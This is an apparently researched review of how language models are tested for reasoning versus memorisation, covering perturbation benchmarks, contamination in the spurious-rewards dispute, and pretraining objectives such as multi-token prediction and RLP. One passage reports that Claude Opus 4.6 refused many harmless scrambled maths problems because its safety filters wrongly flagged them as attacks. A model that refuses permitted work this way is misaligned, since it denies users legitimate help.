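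The variants also contain larger numbers than the originals. Długosz and colleagues measured this by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question. A question with 27 and 45 scores 1.43 + 1.65 = 3.08, while one with 270 and 450 scores 5.08. Once they allowed for the difference in number size, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models. *GSM-Symbolic* argues that harder arithmetic is an unlikely explanation, partly because most of the answers have fewer than five digits. But its argument mainly concerns the drop from the standard variants to more complicated ones with similar numbers, and is less convincing for the drop from the original questions to the standard variants.

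The irrelevant clauses had a different flaw. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 rerun, needed new clauses because Apple never released its own. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable ones, but GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of them truly irrelevant. One rejected clause said that officials had later reviewed three of a player's baskets and confirmed them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which a sensible reader might well include in the total. The rerun reproduced the large drop when it used all the clauses. When it used only the 117 that passed, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost between 0 and 2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

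This is good evidence that ambiguity caused most of the drop in the rerun, though not proof that it did in the original. The two models that audited the clauses often disagreed (one kept 36% of them, the other 12%), but the result was the same with either selection.

### Rewriting a problem without changing its mathematics

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) changes how a problem is written but keeps its numbers. It applies 13 fixed rewritings to each problem from the 2024 and 2025 papers of the AIME, an American school mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Some rewritings reverse the order of the words or mix two problems together word by word. Others lay the text out in a grid, for example in a zigzag. A short program can undo each rewriting exactly, and the prompt explains the rule when decoding needs one. The model has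 to recover the problem and then solve it.

Golikov and colleagues tested five open-weight and three closed models. Averaged over the rewritings, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B. Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. They suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attack. Counting refusals as errors would place it alongside the weakest open models, although their accuracy fell for different reasons.

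Golikov and colleagues' results suggest that the open models had trouble decoding scrambled text, which is a narrower explanation than the paper's conclusion that the models' reasoning is overfitted to the standard presentation of problems. All the models coped fairly well with substituted words, and the open models failed mainly when the rewriting broke up or rearranged the text. On the AIME 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99% when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid and 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Both versions contain the same problem, so most of that loss probably occurred during decoding. A model has to reassemble a scrambled problem piece by piece, so small decoding errors can compound as they do in a long calculation. Each attempt was also limited to 32,000 tokens and counted as wrong if it ran out.

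To test models without any decoding, Golikov and colleagues also gave them several ordinary problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Every open model, from 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, did worse on that problem than when it was the only one in the prompt. This suggests that long earlier working interferes with the work that follows, which is another weakness that has little to do with recall.

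A high score on this benchmark is also hard to interpret. The underlying problems are well known and public, so once a model has undone the rewriting, it can recall the answer as easily as it could from the original text.

### Replacing real facts with invented ones

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) test whether models reason better about things they already know. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of every article by replacing the people, places, dates and quantities. Rules keep each version coherent. For example, if an article mentions fourteen casualties, of whom nine were injured and five died, the new numbers must also add up. The questions therefore require the same reasoning, but the model can no longer draw on what it knows about the subject.

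All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions. For reasoning questions whose answers change with the replacements, the average drop was between 6.5 and 8.1 percentage points. The largest drop for any one type of question was 15.7 points, for a small OLMo 3 model on questions that required inference beyond arithmetic or dates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate model, and its overall score fell from 95.67% to 92.30%. Its error rate rose from 4.33% to 7.70%, so it made 1.78 times as many mistakes.

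The models' mistakes rarely came from ignoring the text and giving the real-world answer. Tighidet and colleagues found that only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions about fictitious articles matched the answer for the real article. So familiarity helps the models, but rarely by supplying the answer. Familiar names might make it easier to keep track of who did what, for example, though the experiment does not show whether that is the reason.

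More reasoning did not close the gap between real and fictitious articles either. For GPT-OSS-20B, the gap was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and about 4.4 at medium and high effort. Accuracy tended to be lowest when the researchers replaced around half of the names and numbers in an article, and recovered somewhat when they replaced all of them. An article that mixes true and false statements about the same subject seems to be harder than a wholly invented one.

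### Pairing an edit with a paraphrase

A paired test checks both whether a model is too sensitive to changes in a question and whether it is not sensitive enough. A single perturbation can check only one of these. Suppose the original question is "A shop has 27 lamps and orders 45 more. How many is that?" The evaluator writes two variants. The first changes 27 to 37, so the answer becomes 82. The second rewords the question but keeps the numbers, so the answer is still 72. A model that has memorised the original answer will tend to answer 72 to both. One that depends on the exact wording may fail on the reworded version. A model that works out the sum should get both right.

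Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied this test in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* to reasoning models of three sizes that DeepSeek built on Qwen2.5. They used school mathematics questions in 11 languages and kept only those that a model could answer in at least one of ten attempts without writing any steps. The model may have recalled the answers to such questions. The English results for the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, were as follows.

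| | No written steps | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| One number changed: model still gives the old answer | 32% | 20% |
| Question paraphrased: model gives the right answer | 81% | 99% |

The first row overstates memorisation. In about 10% of the edited questions, the old answer was still correct despite the new number. The figures also count a question if any of ten attempts produced the old answer. Even so, the drop from 32% to 20% suggests that writing out the steps makes the model less likely to rely on a stored answer. The 81% for paraphrases also calls for some caution, because the researchers selected questions that the model had answered correctly at least once in ten tries, and some of those successes may have been lucky.

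Passing both halves of the test makes recall unlikely but does not rule out a shortcut. A model that adds up every number it finds would correctly answer 72, 82 and 72 to the three lamp questions, but it would get the wrong answer if the shop had 45 lamps and sold 27.

### What robustness to perturbation can prove

The main objection to perturbation tests rests on the same difference between recall and shortcuts. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) argue that robustness alone proves neither understanding nor memorisation. They study natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Their perturbations remove information a human reader would need, such as all the nouns. High accuracy after such edits is suspicious, although it was a good sign in the tests above.

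They measure how much of its performance above chance a model keeps:

$$R = 100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{pert}} - c}{s_{\text{clean}} - c},$$

where $s_{\text{clean}}$ is accuracy on the original items, $s_{\text{pert}}$ is accuracy on the perturbed ones, and $c$ is the accuracy of guessing. With three possible labels, $c$ is 33.3%. A model that falls from 90% to 70% therefore keeps about 65%.

When nouns were removed, models that answered directly kept 36% to 72% on MNLI, an old and widely copied benchmark, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models. This gap could arise even if the models had not memorised MNLI. People who wrote contradictions for MNLI often used words such as "not" and "never", which remain after the nouns are removed, so a model can often guess the label from the second sentence alone.

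To distinguish memorisation from the use of shortcuts, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis created 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen. Some items imitated MNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known cues. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). When they instead kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words such as "not", all seven models tested kept more of their performance on the items that avoided the cues. Shortcuts can explain this pattern, but memorisation cannot, because the items were new.

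Yet the models got 93% to 98% of the intact cue-free items right, so they can apparently solve these problems by drawing the inference. A benchmark full of cues cannot show whether they did. The new set is small, and a single volunteer checked most of its items, but the results were consistent across all the models, which makes the main comparison fairly convincing.

On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that come with passages of evidence, models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance on yes/no questions when given no evidence. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found no sign of cues or memorised questions there, and think there was a third explanation, that the models knew enough biomedicine to answer.

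### Contamination and the spurious-reward episode

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish this from task contamination, in which a model has trained on many examples of the same type of question but not on the test questions themselves. Replacing the test questions can remove the leaked items, but a model may still have practised that type of question extensively.

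The clearest demonstration that contamination can distort research on reasoning began in June 2025 with *Spurious Rewards*, in which Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported an odd result. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, but replaced the usual reward for a correct answer with progressively worse ones. They then tested it on MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition problems, on which it had scored 49.4% before this training.

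| Reward during training | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 29.1 |
| Answer matches the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Answer matches a known wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random, with a 50% chance of reward | 21.4 |
| Answer appears in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss thus produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. But Llama and OLMo models gained little from random or wrong rewards and sometimes got worse. The effect also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models. Correct rewards clearly helped more there, while the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

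Shao and colleagues proposed that training brought out a useful behaviour from pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python code, although it cannot run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers used code, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the rest. After training with any of the rewards, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% or more. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, a rise from 65% to 90% would have increased overall accuracy only from 49.4% to 57.6%. That is about 8 points of the 21.4-point gain, so most of the gain must have come from something else.

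How can random rewards teach a model anything? The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* gives an explanation based on the clip function in GRPO. When rewards are random, a token is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one, so the two normally cancel out. They stop cancelling once a token's probability has moved far enough to reach a limit:

1. If the probability has risen above the upper limit, only negative advantages still have an effect, and they pull it back down.
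2. If it has fallen below the lower limit, only positive advantages have an effect, and they push it back up.
3. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, and can reach either.
4. A token that starts at 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the downward pull never happens, while the upward push still can.

On average, then, random rewards make the model more confident in tokens it already considered likely. That leaves open what those likely tokens are.

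Qwen2.5's correct answers on MATH-500 are largely memorised, according to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. In one example, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B was given only "For how many positive integers $n > 1$ is". It filled in the rest of the question, about whether $2^{24}$ is a perfect $n$th power, and correctly answered 7. On LiveMathBench problems from May 2025, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the questions and answered 2% correctly.

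*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) raises the question of why the model started with such low accuracy if it had already memorised the answers. Part of the reason, according to Wu and colleagues, is that the model did much worse when the prompt used the standard chat format, which it had not been trained on. Much of the apparent gain only restored the accuracy it already had without that format.

They then repeated the training on problems that could not have leaked. A program generated random arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100, fractions, squares and cubes. The answers often had many decimal places, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never have been positive. For a model's answer $a$ and the true value $b$, they used

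$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,1) - 0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},1\right),$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An answer of 631.5 to a problem whose true answer is 632 earns about 0.75. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily, and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts it had made before training. With random rewards, training was unstable and brought no reliable improvement. When the researchers rewarded wrong answers and penalised right ones, performance collapsed.

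The leak is beyond reasonable doubt, but it is less certain that it fully explains the gains. Wu and colleagues argue that if Qwen's mathematical strength were responsible, random rewards should also have worked on the new problems. But those problems are long decimal arithmetic, and a habit that helps with competition mathematics may not help there. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards mainly change how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that random rewards could bring out existing abilities in OLMo-2 and Llama-3.1 as well as Qwen2.5. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the dispute, considers it unresolved because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

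However that dispute ends, a higher score on a benchmark older than the model is weak evidence that a training method improves reasoning, especially if the gain appears in only one family of models. Evaluators can use newly generated problems or keep their test problems hidden, as the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI does. They can also train the model with random rewards as a control. If that produces most of the same gain, the correctness of the reward cannot be the main cause.

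### Checking the steps instead of the answer

All of these tests score final answers, which show little about how the model reached them. Wu and colleagues found that Llama used faulty reasoning to reach the correct answer on exactly one AIME 2025 problem. Because the set has only 30 problems, that answer added 3.3 percentage points to the model's score. Process-based evaluation also scores the intermediate steps, so it can reject such an answer and locate the first error in a wrong solution.

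Nwadike and colleagues recommend judging a model's written reasoning steps by their validity and faithfulness. A step is valid if it is correct and follows from the steps before it. The steps are faithful if they reflect the computation that produced the answer. A grader can check validity from the text alone, for example by verifying that 7 + 5 = 12 and that the 1 carries into the next column. Faithfulness is much harder to check because the computation takes place inside the network.

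A model can recall a valid solution instead of reasoning its way to it. When Qwen completed the truncated MATH-500 problems, it often gave coherent reasoning and well-formed Python with its answers. A grader who saw only the finished text would have given it full marks. Wu and colleagues suspect that the training data included the problems with detailed solutions. Checking the steps therefore works best on problems that are new to the model.

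Liu and colleagues tested how much the answer depends on the steps. They let a model write its full reasoning, cut it off after some fraction $r$, and made the model answer immediately. Let $a(r)$ be the share of problems it then gets right, and $g(r)$ the share of those right answers that already appear in the visible text. Their score is

$$\int_0^1 a(r)\,\big(1-g(r)\big)\,dr,$$

which is high if the model often knows the answer before writing it down. For example, if it gets 60% of problems right after seeing 30% of its reasoning, and the answer has already appeared in a quarter of those cases, that point contributes 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.

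In English, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.53 on school mathematics and 0.06 on AIME problems. So on easy questions, the model can already produce the answer before it writes much of its reasoning, and that reasoning may be closer to an explanation than to a calculation. On hard questions, it rarely gets the answer without writing the steps first. This suggests that the written steps are more informative on hard problems than on easy ones. It doesn't establish that the steps are faithful, since a model might need the extra text and still describe its computation inaccurately.

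A model can also keep writing long after it has reached the answer. Nemotron-32B, which was also trained with reinforcement learning, often stated the correct answer within the first fifth of its reasoning and then kept checking it. Long reasoning is therefore not evidence that a problem needed many steps.

| Test design | What it can detect | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| New names and numbers | Stored answers to particular questions | Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder |
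| An added irrelevant clause | A habit of using every detail | A sensible reader may think the clause matters |
| Reversible rewriting | Dependence on the usual presentation | Decoding errors and refusals look like failures of reasoning |
| Fictitious facts | Help from familiar subjects | A drop does not show how familiarity helped |
| Number edit paired with a paraphrase | Stored answers and dependence on wording | A shortcut can pass both halves |
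| Removing words a reader needs | Cues left in the question | Background knowledge can also supply the answer |
| Completing a truncated question | Test questions copied into the training data | Reworded copies can escape notice |
| Freshly generated problems | Gains that depend on leaked questions | The new problems may be a different task, or a well-practised type |
| Checking written steps | Right answers from wrong reasoning | A model can recall valid steps, or write steps it did not use |

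## Pretraining objectives that reward planning and thinking

Next-token prediction teaches planning poorly when the earlier tokens of an answer reveal the later ones and the text leaves out the steps that the first token depends on. Multi-token prediction and teacherless training try to fix the first problem by making the model predict tokens without seeing the ones just before them. Reinforcement Pre-Training, RLP and thinking mid-training try to fix the second by letting the model write a chain of thought before it continues ordinary text, and rewarding the thought if the continuation is good.

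### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction adds extra output layers, called heads, to a language model. At each position the first head predicts the next token, the second predicts the one after that, and so on up to $k$ tokens ahead. Huang and colleagues use the loss

$$L_{\text{multi}} = -\frac{1}{kT}\sum_{t}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log h_j(x_{t+j}\mid x_{\le t}),$$

where $h_j$ is the probability that head $j$ gives to the token $j$ places ahead, based on the text up to position $t$. With $k = 1$ this is ordinary next-token prediction. After training, the model can write text with the first head alone.

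In the earlier path-star example, the answer was 4, 17, 62, 80, 9. After the start node 4, four heads have to predict 17, 62, 80 and 9 without seeing any of them, so the last three can no longer look up the edge from the previous node. But the fourth head can copy the goal, 9, from the prompt. Finding 80 then takes one lookup backwards from 9, finding 62 takes two, and finding 17 takes three. The extra heads therefore train the model on easier versions of the first step, finding 17, and next-token training lacks these easier versions.

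In practice, two heads were enough for Huang and colleagues' model to reach 100% accuracy after 500,000 examples on the two-path graphs, where next-token training had stayed at 50%. They also analysed a simplified two-layer network on three-node paths, where the second head's target is the goal itself. This target gives the first layer a clean signal to find the goal, and the second layer then finds the node that leads to it. A larger, eight-layer model also worked backward from the goal.

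The benefit goes beyond removing the shortcut. On binary trees, where the lookup fails, multi-token training still did better in most settings, especially with small models or little data. It also improved accuracy on two puzzles. In 3-SAT, where the model must set each variable to true or false so that a list of conditions holds, accuracy rose from 10.4% with one head to 87.5% with seven. In Countdown, where the model must find a calculation that reaches a target from given numbers, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%. These tests used the same kinds of problem as the training.

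### Multi-token prediction on real text

Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues ran the main experiments on real text in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024). They trained models of 300 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on at least 91 billion tokens of code. For each extra prediction head, they removed a layer from the shared part of the network so that the compared models had the same number of parameters. They report no extra training time. The extra heads made the smallest models worse but improved the largest ones. The 13-billion-parameter multi-token model solved 17% more problems than its next-token counterpart on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and 12% more on HumanEval, a similar set.

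Outside programming, the results were mixed. On six standard multiple-choice benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model did as well with two heads as with next-token prediction, and slightly worse with four. On GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, two heads helped after 200 billion tokens of training, but next-token prediction was ahead after 500 billion. Developers now pretrain on trillions of tokens, so an advantage that disappears by 500 billion may be of little use for mathematics.

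Gloeckle and colleagues also tested out-of-distribution generalisation. They trained models of 30 million and 100 million parameters to simplify polynomial expressions with one to five operations, then tested them on expressions with more than five. Multi-token training improved accuracy on both the familiar lengths and the longer ones, and the improvement was larger than that from tripling the model's size. Accuracy on the longer expressions was still low, so the models had not learned a procedure that works at any length.

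Gloeckle and colleagues speculate that the gains come from the objective putting more weight on choice points, the tokens where a text could go in quite different directions, and less on inconsequential tokens. If the model can't predict a choice, it can't predict the tokens that follow from it either, so the same uncertainty adds to the loss of several heads at several positions. With $n$ heads, a choice point affects $n(n+1)/2$ terms of the loss, while an inconsequential token affects $n$. With four heads, that is 10 terms compared with 4.

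Better data can sometimes have the same effect. In another of their experiments, two-token prediction helped very small models learn to complete a name they had already seen in a story. Most of the advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the models mostly on books instead of children's stories.

DeepSeek-V3 and other large models have since used versions of multi-token prediction. This is weak evidence that it improves reasoning, because developers may also have adopted it for speed. The extra heads can draft several tokens for the model to check at once, which made Gloeckle and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model about three times faster at generating code.

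Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* that predicting a few tokens ahead mostly captures short-range dependencies. They instead train an extra head to predict a compact summary of the text to come. According to *Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026), the summary can be the set of words that occur later, or a vector from a second model that reads the text backwards.

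### Hiding the answer so far

Teacherless training goes further and hides the whole answer. The model receives the prompt $q$ followed by meaningless dummy tokens, and has to predict every token of the answer $s$ at once:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(s_i \mid q, \text{dummy tokens}).$$

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu et al., 2025) tested a mixture of this objective and the next-token loss on tasks with many right answers. One task, sibling discovery, resembles learning from triplets such as "Lyon, Nice, France", which name two cities and the country they share. The model has to produce new triplets without ever seeing a list of which cities belong to which country.

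A sensible way to produce "Lyon, Nice, France" is to choose the country first and then two of its cities, but the country comes last in the text. In next-token training, the model predicts "France" with "Lyon, Nice" already given, which is easy, so the training does little to teach it to choose a country in advance. It then has to learn directly which cities can follow Lyon. With 10 countries of 50 cities each, that means learning 24,500 ordered pairs of cities from the same country, instead of 500 links between cities and countries.

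The researchers scored each model by the share of its outputs that were valid, absent from the training data and not repeats of one another. Teacherless training raised this score on all four tasks when they fine-tuned Gemma, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. The score rose nearly fivefold on sibling discovery and on a similar task, finding three nodes that all link to one another. The model also copied far fewer outputs from its training data, and copying was the main reason for low scores under next-token training.

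Small models benefited less from teacherless training, which is hard to optimise at that size, and an 86-million-parameter GPT-2 gained little or nothing. A diffusion model of about the same size did up to five times better than next-token training. Diffusion models start from a fully masked sequence and fill it in over several steps, so they don't have to choose the first token before the others.

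These results extend the path-star work because reversing the answer would not help on three of the four tasks, which have no natural starting token. But Nagarajan and colleagues describe the novelty as in-distribution, since the new outputs follow the same pattern as the training examples. They trained each model until its score levelled off, not to a fixed compute budget, and they expect the gap to narrow with more data. On news summaries, teacherless training made the larger models' text only slightly more varied at a given quality.

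### Reinforcement Pre-Training

Hiding tokens forces the model to plan inside the network. Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, let it plan in writing. The model reads the start of a text, writes a chain of thought $c$ and then predicts what comes next, $y$. The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y \text{ exactly matches the start of the real continuation,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

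and the match has to end where a token ends. If the text is "347 + 285 = 632" and the model stops at the equals sign, it can write out the carrying before predicting 632. The method is therefore RLVR, with the text itself supplying the answers, and in principle any document can become a source of questions.

Training a model to think before each prediction takes a lot of compute, because the model writes a long chain of thought to predict very little text. Dong and colleagues' main run used GRPO for 1,000 updates, with eight attempts at each of 256 positions per update, or about two million rollouts in total. They saved some compute by using a small model to find hard-to-predict tokens and skipping the rest.

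Despite its name, the method has not replaced pretraining. It was applied to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained on long chains of thought, using 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions. On unseen problems from the same collection, accuracy on the hardest tokens rose to 23.8%, from 20.4% for the original model when it predicted directly. Scores on two broad exams also rose, with MMLU-Pro going from 68.9% to 71.1% and SuperGPQA from 36.1% to 39.0%.

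After ordinary RLVR, the new model scored 58.3% on 200 further questions, compared with 52.7% for the original, a lead of about 11 questions. Dong and colleagues also tried next-token training on the same mathematics texts, which cut the original model's score from 51.2% to 10.7%. That is a poor baseline, since the training presumably stopped the model from reasoning at length. The comparison with the original model is more informative, but it does not control for compute.

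### RLP: rewarding the gain in probability

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, replace the all-or-nothing reward with a graded one. For a token $x_t$ and a thought $c$, it is

$$r(c) = \log p_{\text{think}}(x_t) - \log p_{\text{copy}}(x_t).$$

The first term comes from the current model after it has written the thought. The second comes from a slowly updated copy that predicts the token without thinking. If the copy gives the real next token a log-probability of −2.0 and the current model, with its thought, gives it −0.5, the reward is −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5. These log-probabilities correspond to probabilities of about 14% and 61%.

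The model samples a group of $G$ thoughts at the same position and compares their rewards, much as in GRPO:

$$A_i = \frac{G}{G-1}\big(r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)\big).$$

If four thoughts receive rewards of 1.5, 0.5, 0 and −0.4, the mean is 0.4 and the advantages are about 1.47, 0.13, −0.53 and −1.07. The update changes the probability of the tokens in the thoughts, and there is no separate next-token loss. Because the reward is graded, the model can learn from a group in which every thought helped a little or every thought did harm.

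After each update, the copy moves a thousandth of the way towards the current model. Comparing the two would soon give rewards near zero if the copy followed too closely, but with a fixed copy the model could keep getting rewards for old improvements.

In the experiments, the model wrote 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens for one randomly chosen token in each document. A training step took 12.5 seconds, compared with 5.5 for ordinary training. Shorter thoughts would take less compute, but with a limit of 64 tokens, the average score on seven benchmarks fell to 11.5%, below the untrained model's 34.0%. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the average was 42.2%, and doubling that limit barely raised it.

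Hatamizadeh and colleagues did match compute in one comparison. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 170 million tokens with RLP and on 6 billion tokens with next-token prediction, which they estimate needs at least as much computation. The average score rose from 34.2% to 43.4% with RLP and to 38.0% with next-token prediction. This is the strongest evidence that the objective itself helps. RLP also beat their own run of Reinforcement Pre-Training, by 1.7 points when both used the same documents and by 7.2 points when both also rewarded the same number of tokens.

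The following averages come from other runs, in which every model later received the same supervised fine-tuning and RLVR.

| Model and training | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, no extra pretraining | 30.3% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, more next-token training | 30.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, RLP | 36.0% | 42.5% |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B, next-token training only | 42.8% | 65.3% |
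| Nemotron-Nano-12B, RLP | 61.3% | 68.1% |

Post-training raises scores further but shrinks RLP's lead, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues say the gains compound. For the smaller model, the lead over extra next-token training falls from 5.2 points to 2.6. For Nemotron, a 12-billion-parameter model from Nvidia, the lead falls from 18.5 points to 2.8. Part of the smaller model's early lead comes from a weak baseline, because extra next-token training cut the baseline's score on MMLU, a broad exam, from 50.1% to 42.0%.

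RLP raised the Nemotron model's MMLU score from 54.1% to 78.8% using only 250 million tokens, after the model had already trained on 19.8 trillion. So little extra training is unlikely to have added much new knowledge. It probably made existing knowledge easier to use, which post-training would mostly have done anyway. The 2.8-point gain that remained after post-training is a better estimate of what RLP adds to a finished model. The largest model tested, Qwen3-14B, improved from 60.7% to 65.0% before post-training.

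### Thinking during mid-training

In ordinary prose, an exact-match reward gives no credit for a correct paraphrase. If the original text is "giving a total of 72 lamps" and the model writes "so the shop now has 72", Reinforcement Pre-Training gives no reward. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) avoids this by having the model write several tokens and comparing its internal vectors for those tokens with its vectors for the real text. Thinking mid-training, which researchers at Meta first described in January 2026, uses another language model as a judge.

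The current version of that work is by Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*. The method has three steps:

1. The language model GPT-OSS-120B inserts short thoughts at suitable places in web pages and mathematical texts.
2. The student model trains on half of these texts with the usual next-token loss, which counts both the original words and the thoughts.
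3. On the other half, the student reads the start of a passage, writes its own thought and continues the passage. GPT-OSS-120B compares the continuation with the original and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

Tan and colleagues chose Llama-3-8B as the main student because it had not already been through mid-training. They averaged its scores on four mathematics benchmarks and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, before and after standard RLVR on mathematics.

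| Mid-training | Tokens | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.8% | 12.0% |
| Original texts | 10.5 billion | 10.0% | 16.5% |
| Texts with thoughts | 10.5 billion | 22.2% | 34.8% |
| Texts with thoughts, then reinforcement learning | 11 billion | 33.9% | 38.4% |

Most of the final gain comes from the supervised phase, and reinforcement learning adds another 3.6 points. The second and third rows use equal numbers of tokens but not equal compute, because the comparison leaves out the compute that the 120-billion-parameter model used to write the thoughts. More importantly, the student learned from a much stronger reasoner and neither baseline did, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of thinking during mid-training from the benefit of copying a good teacher. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) added mathematics to the pretraining data and found that ordinary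 text can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning.

Qwen3-8B, a stronger base model, improved much less. The average of its five scores started at 59.0%, fell to 42.9% after supervised training on texts with thoughts, and rose to 59.5% after reinforcement learning. Its GPQA-Diamond score rose by 3.7 points overall, while its school mathematics score fell by 1.6. Llama probably gained so much because it had hardly learned to write out its reasoning, whereas Qwen already had.

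### Do higher scores mean less memorisation?

Dong and colleagues argue that their method promotes understanding instead of memorising the next token. Their reward cannot ensure understanding, and neither can the rewards in RLP or thinking mid-training, because they depend only on how well the model continues the text. If the text is a competition problem that the model saw earlier in training, the model can earn as much reward by recalling the published solution as by working it out.

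The evaluations of these three methods do little to show whether the gains come from reasoning or recall, because they use standard public benchmarks without the altered numbers, changed rules or longer problems that could expose recall. The Qwen2.5 case showed that a large gain on MATH-500 can come from answers a model had already memorised. On AIME 2025, the most recent test in the RLP paper, RLP's lead over more next-token training was 1.2 points after post-training, or about a third of a problem.

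The evidence for multi-token methods is better, although the experiments are small. Nagarajan and colleagues counted copied outputs directly and found fewer, and Gloeckle and colleagues tested models on longer expressions than those in training. But better behaviour does not guarantee that a model has learned the rules behind a task, and *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) warns that models with multi-token training may still learn shortcuts around those rules.

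One result counts against memorisation as the source of RLP's gains. Hatamizadeh and colleagues used RLP to train Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics texts alone and, separately, on science texts alone. The science texts raised its average on mathematics benchmarks from 36.0% to 49.2%, slightly more than the mathematics texts did (48.2%). The model is very unlikely to have learned the benchmark answers from the science texts. It may have learned to reason better, or only become more reliable at using mathematics it already knew, including solutions memorised during its original pretraining.

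## Pretraining data and limits on stored examples

Developers can also add training text that shows how to solve problems while keeping next-token prediction as the objective. With the same objective, they can make it harder for the model to store its training text item by item, for example by penalising large weights or removing repeated passages.

### Which documents shape an answer

A pretraining corpus contains both answers and explanations of how to reach them. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, investigated which of these two models from the company Cohere drew on. The direct test would be to remove a document, train the model again and see how the probability of an answer changes. This would cost far too much, so they estimated the change with influence functions. If $f$ is the log-probability of an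 answer, the influence of a document $x$ is approximately

$$I(x) = -\nabla f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(x,\theta).$$

The last factor, the gradient of the document's loss, shows how training on the document pushes the parameters. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse accounts for how freely the parameters can move in each direction. The first factor converts that movement into a change in the answer's log-probability. A positive score means that the document made the answer more likely.

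Ruis and colleagues scored a sample of 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, by how much each document influenced answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions per model. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations. Documents that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the others too, even though the questions used different numbers. Factual questions mostly did not share influential documents.

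The researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answers. They found answers to 55% of the factual questions with the 7-billion-parameter model and 30% with the 35-billion-parameter one. For reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and 0%. Missing data can't explain these low figures, because answers to individual steps often appeared elsewhere in the sample. For slope questions, the influential documents often showed the method instead, such as a JavaScript function that computes $(y_2-y_1)/(x_2-x_1)$. Documents of this kind ranked in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one.

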